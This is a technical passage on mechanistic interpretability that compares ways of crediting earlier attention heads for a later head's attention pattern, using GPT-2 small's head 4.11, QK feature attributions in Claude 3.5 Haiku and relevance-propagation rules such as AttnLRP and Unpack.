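Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention, on average, as all other tokens combined. The head's pattern barely changed when a researcher averaged the position embeddings in groups of ten, so that neighboring tokens had identical ones. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that the head compares position embeddings.

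The head might instead rely on position information from earlier attention. Because of the causal mask, an early head that spreads its attention evenly gathers different information at each position. To test this, the researcher left the position embeddings intact and zeroed the attention from every fifth position to the position before it in layers 0 to 3. This disturbed head 4.11's attention pattern.

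A follow-up test averaged the position information in the residual stream, again in groups of ten. Averaging just before head 2.2, an earlier and less precise previous-token head, badly damaged that head's pattern, while averaging just before 4.11 did little damage. The researcher concluded that 4.11 combines signals from at least six earlier heads (1.0, 2.2, 2.4, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.7). These attend to recent tokens other than the current one, so the previous token gets the most attention.

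The blocking experiment shows that 4.11 depends on earlier attention to the previous position, but it doesn't divide the credit among the six heads. It altered 48 heads at once, and everything computed after them could change as a result. Removing information at a position also changes both the query formed there and the key that later tokens' queries are compared with. The results were pictures of attention patterns on a single prompt, with no control that blocked some other position. The experiment also zeroed weights after the softmax, which leaves rows that sum to less than 1. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* and *Represented Is Not Computed* instead block the score before the softmax, which redistributes the attention.

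Other work supports parts of this account. Wang and colleagues had found by path patching that 4.11 and 2.2 are the main heads that affect the IOI answer through the induction heads' keys. This confirms 4.11's effect on later heads but doesn't show what guides its own attention. Franco and Crovella later found that 4.11 mainly uses one direction of its QK matrix, which would fit several earlier heads writing the same signal. To divide the credit, we would have to remove the six heads' contributions to 4.11's query and keys, first one head at a time and then in groups.

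### When attribution and intervention disagree

When an attribution and an intervention disagree, the easiest way to find the cause is to return to the strict test, where we replace the head's output with zero, freeze the scale and change only the direct path. If they still disagree, the code or the split is wrong. If they agree, we can relax one condition at a time until the disagreement returns.

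#### Saturated or redundant contributions

If removing a head lowers the log-odds by the predicted amount but barely changes the attention weight, the pattern is saturated. For example, removing either of the redundant heads M and N lowers the target's log-odds by the full 4 but barely changes its weight. Removing both shows whether either head alone was enough to maintain the attention. Removing heads one at a time can't rule out this redundancy, however many we test.

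#### Self-repair

Later components sometimes compensate for an ablated head, which researchers call self-repair. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that these backup heads also move names in ordinary text, so they do more than compensate for ablation. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the repair on this task to heads 10.7 and 11.10, which have less to suppress once the name movers' prediction disappears.

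Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. We can measure repair of a score difference the same way. If an earlier head contributes 3 to the difference and removing it lowers the difference by only 1.2, other changes have restored 1.8. To locate these changes, we can follow *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which adds up how much each later component's direct effect changes after an ablation.

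Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair is common but incomplete in several model families, and that it varies greatly between tokens. We can't apply their percentages to attention patterns, because they measured effects on logits. They also note, anecdotally, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. In a path-patching test of a later head's attention, other heads can compensate only if they lie between the two heads and we let them respond. Compensation after the later head can hide an effect on the answer, but it can't change the attention we measured.

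#### Normalization and unrealistic inputs

Some apparent self-repair comes from layer normalization. If removing a head reduces the normalization scale, the rest of the residual vector gets larger, which offsets part of the expected drop.

For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalization scale fell on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with a resampled one, 98.75% when they used the mean and 100% when they used zero. They estimate that, across many layers, normalization alone offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. Because ablation can put a model in states that no real input would produce, they recommend freezing the scale, using path patching or avoiding zero ablation.

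Controls help rule out effects that any disruption would cause. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) repeats its patches on the same number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit. It also takes replacement outputs from prompts that follow the same rule but contain different tokens. An effect that persists with these replacements can't depend on the particular tokens.

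#### A mismatched baseline

The choice of baseline affects interventions as much as credits. For example, a head that writes the same vector on every prompt may have a large effect when its output is replaced with zero and none when it is replaced with the mean. We should therefore compare each intervention with an attribution that uses the same baseline before concluding that the two disagree.

### From the attention pattern to the answer

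A confirmed effect on attention may not change the model's answer. The later head may copy similar information from both tokens, or other heads may supply the same information. The researcher who studied head 4.11 also edited its pattern directly, on a prompt that GPT-2 small continues with "turtle" with 99% probability. The edit pointed the head at the wrong previous token, so that the induction heads would copy "pirate" instead. This made little difference until the researcher also doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%. The other previous-token heads had probably been enough to keep the original answer.

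A sharp pattern isn't evidence of importance either. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares two first-layer heads in a model for tabular data. Their attention was almost equally concentrated, but ablating one had a large effect on the output and ablating the other had almost none.

A more direct test changes only the later head's attention pattern and keeps its values fixed. Sun and colleagues did this for head 24 in layer 17 of Llama-3 8B, which copies the answer option it attends to. They ran the model on a persuasive prompt but replaced that head's attention pattern with the one from a neutral prompt. The probability of the right answer rose by 42.10 percentage points on average, compared with 47.28 when they replaced the head's whole output. Most of the head's influence on the answer therefore came from where it attended.

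To link that attention to earlier layers, they used two further interventions:

- **Freezing:** they patched an earlier layer's attention output but held the later heads' patterns at their original values. This suppressed the change in the answer.
- **Replay:** they saved the patterns that resulted from the earlier patch and inserted only those into an otherwise untouched run. This reproduced much of the change.

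For a single pair of heads, we can combine these tests with path patching. We replace the earlier head's output only where it feeds the later head's query or keys, save the resulting attention pattern, and insert that pattern into a fresh run while letting all later components respond. The change in the logits shows how much the earlier head affects the answer through the later head's attention pattern. If the answer still changes a lot when we ablate the earlier head everywhere but freeze this pattern, the rest of the earlier head's effect comes through other paths, such as the values or other heads.

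## From one attention pattern to a whole circuit

An earlier head can redirect a later head's attention without changing the model's answer, so its share of the credit for the attention pattern may differ from its share of the credit for the answer. To credit the earlier head with part of the answer, we have to go back through the softmax and weight each change in attention by the information the later head moved as a result.

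For one later head and one destination token, let $m_j$ be the amount the head would add to the answer's logit if it put all its attention on source token $j$. This depends on the value at that token and not on the attention pattern. The head's direct contribution to the logit is the weighted average $\bar m = \sum_j A_j m_j$. If an earlier head contributes $c_j$ to each score, and we turn those contributions up by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, the logit changes by about

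$$\varepsilon \sum_j A_j\,(m_j - \bar m)\,c_j.$$

This is the softmax derivative again, with $m_j - \bar m$ as an extra factor. Raising a token's score matters only if what the head copies from that token differs from what it copies on average.

In the constructed example with heads A, B and C, suppose $m_j$ is 2 for the target, −2 for the rival and 0 for the third token, as if the later head copied names and the rival were the wrong name. Removing one earlier head at a time from the scores gives:

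| Removed | Target's weight | Later head's contribution to the logit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.947 | 1.880 | – |
| A | 0.468 | 0.810 | 1.070 |
| B | 0.909 | 1.728 | 0.152 |
| C | 0.947 | 1.880 | 0 |

If $m_j$ were 2 for all three tokens, the attention weights would change in the same way, but every drop would be zero.

The calculation is this short only because the later head's output goes straight to the logit. In a whole circuit, other heads and MLP layers process that output before it reaches the logit, so we need a rule for passing credit back through each of them.

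### What fixed attention patterns leave out

The simplest rule is to treat attention patterns as constants, as Anthropic's first attribution graphs did. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Holding the patterns fixed keeps every edge between two features linear. In the example above, such a graph assigns the whole 1.880 to whatever wrote the values that the later head copied. Heads A, B and C get no credit because they acted only through the later head's query.

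Kamath and colleagues report that for many prompts the missing information made the graphs useless. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended and gave it three dates, labeled A to C, to choose from. The graph had a strong edge from the "B" token to the answer "B", which shows that the model copied the letter. It didn't show how the model chose that letter over the other two, which is the interesting part. Each edge also combined the contributions of all the heads that could have carried the information, so the graph didn't show which heads to investigate.

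Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had reached a similar view in *Progress on Attention*, an informal research update from the same company. After trying several ways of describing what attention layers move, they concluded that the core remaining problem was explaining why models attend where they do.

### Scores as sums over pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues fill this gap with what they call QK attributions. They apply the pairwise split of a score to features instead of component outputs. The features come from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a residual vector from a few active directions. At the destination and source tokens, write

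$$x_d = \sum_a \alpha_a f_a + b + e_d, \qquad x_s = \sum_{a'} \beta_{a'} f_{a'} + b + e_s,$$

where the $f$ are feature directions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their activations at the two tokens, $b$ is the autoencoder's bias, and $e$ is the part it failed to rebuild. Before scaling, the score is then

$$\sum_{a,a'} \alpha_a \beta_{a'}\; f_a^{\top} W_Q W_K^{\top} f_{a'} \;+\; \text{the terms that involve a bias or an error}.$$

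The researchers sort the terms by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones.

They also measure how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph, which they call its head loading. For an edge from a feature $f$ at token $s$ to a feature $g$ at token $d$ in the next layer, with activations $\beta$ and $\alpha$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$\alpha\,\beta\; A^{(h)}_{ds}\; f^{\top} W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}\, g.$$

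This works only between adjacent layers. If two features are many layers apart, the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. Putting a set of features at every layer cuts each chain into single steps. The drawback is that attributions through the MLP layers, which were linear in the first graphs, are no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the exact prompt analyzed.

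The loadings show which heads carried an edge, and the QK attributions show why those heads had high scores. They are in different units, so together they don't give an earlier component's share of the answer. To get that share, we would still need the factor $A_j(m_j - \bar m)$ or an intervention.

#### Is a banana yellow?

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if we replace "yellow" with "red". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does this.

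In both graphs, the answer traced back to features on the "banana" token. Many of these were generic features of nouns, and the differences between the two prompts didn't explain the different answers. But one group of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried the edge in the yellow prompt, and another group, the discordance heads, carried it in the red one.

The QK attributions explained the switch. The query contained a color feature and the key contained banana features. Yellow paired with banana raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, and red paired with banana did the opposite. So the comparison between the color and the fruit happens in the attention scores, which the first graphs left out.

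To test this, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved as expected on "18+5=23?" and its false counterpart with 6, so their role isn't limited to colors. The intervention is good evidence that the query features matter, but it doesn't show which earlier heads supplied them.

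#### The limits of QK attributions

A QK attribution explains only one attention score. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions, including negative ones, for every source token, but they have no automatic way to identify the important competitors. When there is a natural competitor, we can partly solve this problem by subtracting its table of feature pairs from the target's, as we did with components.

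The error terms can make it hard to trace a circuit further back. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's answer. But when the researchers tried to find how the model had computed the feature, error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

Several heads also tend to do the same job. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, the researchers had to change the keys of roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to stop it from repeating the name. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads had been compensating.

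### Features or heads as the units of credit

Unlike heads, features usually have readable labels, and they can separate several signals that one head wrote at the same time. A row labeled "yellow, with banana" explains a score better than one labeled "head 14.3, with MLP 2".

But we can't tell from a feature alone which components wrote it. Three earlier heads and an MLP may each have written part of the "yellow" signal, and the feature table combines their contributions in a single entry. To learn how earlier heads shaped an attention pattern, we have to trace the feature back through the previous layers or split the query by head and feature at once, as Makelov and colleagues did for name mover 10.0. Unlike a split by component, a split by feature also depends on a trained dictionary, which leaves an error term.

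Some evidence suggests that single heads aren't the natural units. Jermyn and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer whose features could each travel through a mixture of heads. When they limited every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They also found that one dictionary for the value vectors of two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries. They ask readers to treat these results as preliminary. The results also concern what heads move. The replacement layer took its attention patterns from the original model, so it can't show whether the causes of those patterns are spread across heads in the same way.

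#### Finding a feature's subspace in the queries and keys

A sparse autoencoder chooses features that rebuild the residual stream, which may not be the distinctions that a given head uses. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* avoids this by working directly with one head's queries and keys, using the comparison described earlier. For each query $q$, take a key $k^+$ that matches it in the chosen property and a key $k^-$ that doesn't. The difference

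$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^{\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^{\top}\big]$$

isolates that property. Its leading singular vectors span the property's subspace in the queries and in the keys, and the number needed to account for 99% of the squared size of the matrix gives the subspace's dimension.

In a toy head with known features, the method recovered the correct dimensions as long as the head had room for all the features. When it didn't, the head represented two features in overlapping directions, and the method could not separate them.

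The paper then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. One test used prompts that list which object is in which box and end with a question about one of the objects, such as the jam. The Llama heads that attended to the right box used two signals. One encoded the object's place in the list and usually took up 2 or 3 dimensions, and the other encoded which object it was and took up 9 or 10. Swapping two boxes' key coordinates in either signal's subspace moved some of the attention to the wrong box. Swapping them in both subspaces moved most of it, while the same swap in random subspaces had a negligible effect.

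With the subspaces in hand, we can split a query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder:

$$q = q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{identity}} + q_{\perp}, \qquad z_j = \frac{k_j\cdot q_{\text{order}} + k_j\cdot q_{\text{identity}} + k_j\cdot q_{\perp}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

The remainder is the part of each score that the two chosen features don't explain. If the subspaces overlap, we credit the shared part to whichever one we remove first. All of these steps are linear, so we can combine them with a split by head, applying them to each earlier head's piece of the query to find which heads supplied the order signal.

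#### Attributions for one head across many texts

A feature pair that explains a head on one prompt may describe the head poorly in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for checking this. The tool shows a head's attention patterns on a large sample of texts and computes feature attributions for any pair of tokens, both for the attention score and for what the head copies.

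In one example, a head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest term in the attention score pairs a feature for the vowel sound at the end of the current line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head copies the same thing as in ordinary induction, so the rhyme affects only where it attends.

In the most relevant case, which comes from a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The largest term in the attention score pairs an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key. The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, but a head in an earlier layer attends from it to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and writes Zambian features, including this one, to the position of "a". This is an example of key composition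 in a production model that we couldn't have found from the words alone.

Luger and colleagues tested the match by replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the weight fell to 0.08. Across 51 other African countries the median was 0.27, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original 0.87. These swaps change the query, so they don't test how much of the attention depends on the earlier head. Testing that would require removing the earlier head's output at "a" from the later head's keys.

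Two other heads show what single attributions can miss. One joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its attributions suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Another head selects the relevant item in multiple-choice questions, sentiment labels and dialogues, using a different set of features for each. The dictionary represents these features as nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them to similar directions, so counting them separately would make one mechanism look like three.

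### Rules for passing credit through the softmax

With feature attributions, a person still has to trace the circuit one step at a time. A backward rule automates this by starting at the answer and dividing the credit for it among earlier and earlier components. At each attention head, the rule must specify how to handle the softmax and how much credit to send along the query, key and value routes.

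#### Using the softmax derivative

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts with the answer's unembedding vector and carries it backward through the model, adjusting it at every layer. A component's credit is the dot product of its output with the vector that reaches it. This takes one forward and one backward pass, however many components there are.

At an attention head, the vector for the query route is

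$$g_Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\, W_Q \sum_j \delta_j\, k_j, \qquad \delta_j = A_j\,(m_j - \bar m),$$

with the normalization weights folded into $W_Q$ and any rotary encoding undone. If an earlier head wrote $o_d$ at the destination token, then $o_d \cdot g_Q$ equals $\sum_j \delta_j c_j$, the small-change formula from the start of this section. The key route works in the same way, with queries in place of keys and a sum over all the destination tokens that can attend to the source token.

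We can't simply add the three routes together, because the value route already accounts for the head's whole contribution. Jantsch and colleagues therefore give each route a weight. By default, values get 0.5 and queries and keys get 0.25 each.

AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, arrives at the same result by another path. Relevance propagation divides the output's value backward through the layers. At a product of two factors, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each, so the attention weights get half and the values get half. It then passes the weights' part back to the scores with

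$$R(z_j) = z_j\Big(R(A_j) - A_j \sum_k R(A_k)\Big),$$

and splits that equally between queries and keys. Since $R(A_j)$ is $\tfrac12 A_j m_j$, the right side is $\tfrac12 \delta_j z_j$. If we leave aside the small constant that AttnLRP adds for numerical stability, an earlier head's credit through the query is therefore a quarter of $\sum_j \delta_j c_j$, just as in Layer-wise Target Propagation with its default weights.

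#### Dividing the score in proportion

Unpack, the method of Chen and colleagues, doesn't differentiate the softmax. It first divides a head's credit $I$ among the source tokens according to what the head copied from each, and then divides each token's part among the earlier components according to their shares of the score:

$$I_j = I\,\frac{A_j m_j}{D(\{A_k m_k\})}, \qquad I_Q^{(i)} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_j I_j\, \frac{c_j^{(i)}}{D(\{c_j^{(k)}\})}.$$

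The second formula is for the query route. The key route uses the pieces of the key in the same way, and the value route uses each component's share of the copied value. The method labels each step as query, key or value, so it produces paths such as "embedding, then MLP 0, then S-inhibition head 8.6 through its values".

$D$ is the sum of its arguments unless positive and negative terms nearly cancel. In that case, Unpack replaces the sum with 0.8 times the total of their absolute values, keeping the sign, so that dividing by a tiny number doesn't inflate the credit. In a check on ten IOI prompts without this adjustment, the method's main comparison, between the first and second mentions of the repeated name, had the opposite sign.

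The rule divides raw scores, so it brings back the problem of shared shifts. The query route also gets a third of the credit when all the tokens have the same value, and the attention pattern therefore can't matter. (For measuring a single link between two components, outside this backward pass, Chen and colleagues subtract the mean contribution first, which removes shared shifts.)

#### Keeping the weights constant

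CP-LRP, another version of relevance propagation, assigns all of a head's relevance to the values and none to the queries or keys. The first attribution graphs used the same rule.

The table applies these rules to the constructed example and adds two calculations from earlier sections for comparison. The last row applies integrated gradients to the later head's contribution to the logit instead of to the target's attention weight.

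| Rule | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the head and recompute the softmax | 1.070 | 0.152 | 0 |
| Constant weights (CP-LRP) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax derivative, weighted by 1/4 (Layer-wise Target Propagation, AttnLRP) | 0.085 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Score shares, weighted by 1/3 (Unpack) | 0.473 | −0.004 | 0.160 |
| Integrated gradients, query route only | 1.336 | 0.544 | 0 |

The derivative gets the order right, but its values are small even before the weighting, at 0.340 for A and 0.049 for B, because the attention pattern is saturated. Unpack gives C, which does nothing, a third as much credit as A, and gives B, which helps, slightly negative credit.

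#### The route weights are a convention

The difference between a quarter and a third comes from how we group a product. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, splitting the credit equally between the two inputs of each multiplication. If we multiply 2 and 3 first, the three factors get 6, 6 and 12. If we multiply 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Both groupings compute the same function, and setting any one factor to zero removes all 24.

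Attention multiplies queries by keys and then, after the softmax, multiplies the result by values. Splitting the credit in half at each product gives queries and keys a quarter each and values a half. For a simple product of three factors, Shapley values would give each factor a third. Both sets of weights are fixed in advance, so we shouldn't compare the sizes of credits from different routes as if the method had measured them.

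### How the backward rules perform

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Jantsch and colleagues ranked all attention heads and MLP neurons by credit and removed or restored the top ones. Their method's combined score was 123.50 on a set of factual statements, against 92.77 for the best alternative. On the IOI task it scored 86.87, lower than the 92.92 from a much simpler method that ranks attention heads by the size of their activations.

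A comparison with activation patching is more informative. Across the model's 1,024 attention heads on the IOI task, the credits correlated at 0.80 with the effects measured by patching, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation across all 1,024 heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise. The method was also much faster than patching, taking 129 seconds rather than 5,371 seconds on a dataset with longer texts.

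The best route weights depended on whether the researchers were ranking input tokens or internal components. For tokens, the method worked best with 50–70% of the weight on the routes that carry content. For components, it worked best with about 20% on those routes and the rest on queries, keys and MLP gates. This suggests that a rule that treats attention weights as constant would miss a lot when ranking components. However, the test changed the route weights for attention and MLPs together, so we don't know how much of the difference is due to attention.

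Chen and colleagues tested Unpack on 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. They started from each type of head and ranked the earlier heads along the route that Wang and colleagues had identified:

| Later heads | Route | Earlier heads | Median rank | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Query | S-inhibition | 1 | 100% |
| S-inhibition | Value | Duplicate-token | 1 | 95% |
| S-inhibition | Value | Induction | 2 | 96% |
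| Induction | Key | Previous-token | 3 | 98% |

"Found" means that at least one of the expected heads was among the top 100 components. These results are encouraging for a method that needs one run of the model and no interventions, but the researchers had to choose the route in advance. Without that restriction, MLP layers and early heads build up large credits simply because so many paths pass through them.

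The full rankings also contain links that aren't in the original account. Duplicate-token heads had a median rank of fourth among inputs to the S-inhibition heads' keys, and the method found them there in 91% of cases. The duplicate-token heads may influence where the S-inhibition heads attend as well as what information they carry. Patching the keys alone would measure the influence on attention.

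On the same prompts, the best version of Unpack gave the most credit to the correct name in 97% of cases, compared with 21% for a version that followed only the key route. The second version also left out the values, which the researchers didn't test on their own, so the difference isn't evidence that the query route is needed.

Their removal test covers larger models but uses a simpler quantity. In five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they rated each component by how much it varied later heads' attention scores, then subtracted its output from the input to all later attention layers. Within a layer, removing higher-rated components generally damaged the model's predictions more, with average rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.86. But the subtraction changes the later heads' values as well as their queries and keys, so the damage doesn't all come from changes in attention.

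### When constant weights came closer to the measured effects

You et al. compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT-base, an older model that reads text in both directions, trained to classify the sentiment of sentences (the SST dataset) and film reviews (IMDB). For each text, they masked one token at a time and recorded how much the predicted logit changed. They then correlated these leave-one-out effects with the credit each method gave to the tokens.

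| | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, which propagates through the weights | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP, which keeps the weights constant | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On SST, ignoring the query and key routes more than doubled the correlation. When the researchers kept the weights constant in only some layers, most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. In earlier layers, propagating through the weights could work better. On IMDB, the overall difference was negligible. In a second test, which removed tokens in order of credit, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST and CP-LRP slightly better on IMDB.

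You et al. attribute much of the error to the softmax rule, which extrapolates from the slope at the current scores even though removing a token is a large change. They also point out that uniform attention can be a head's default behavior, in which case relevance passed back through the weights may not reflect any evidence from the input.

This is another reason to distrust the softmax derivative as a measure of how much an earlier head matters. For a single later head, we can recompute the softmax instead, or use integrated gradients if the credits have to sum to the total effect.

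The comparison doesn't show that queries and keys have little influence on answers. Masking a token removes everything a head could have copied from it, so a method that tracks only the copied content can do well on this test. A method that adds a poor estimate of the query and key routes can do worse even if those routes matter. Treating attention weights as constant also gives every earlier head zero credit for a later head's attention pattern, which is wrong whenever the earlier head changed the answer by changing where the later head attended. This happens in the banana example and in the persuasion experiment by Sun and colleagues.

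The test also measured credit for input tokens in a small classifier, so it doesn't show how the rules compare for attention heads in a large language model. A more relevant test would combine path patching with replay, as described earlier, and compare the change in the logit with the credit each rule assigns to the query or key route.
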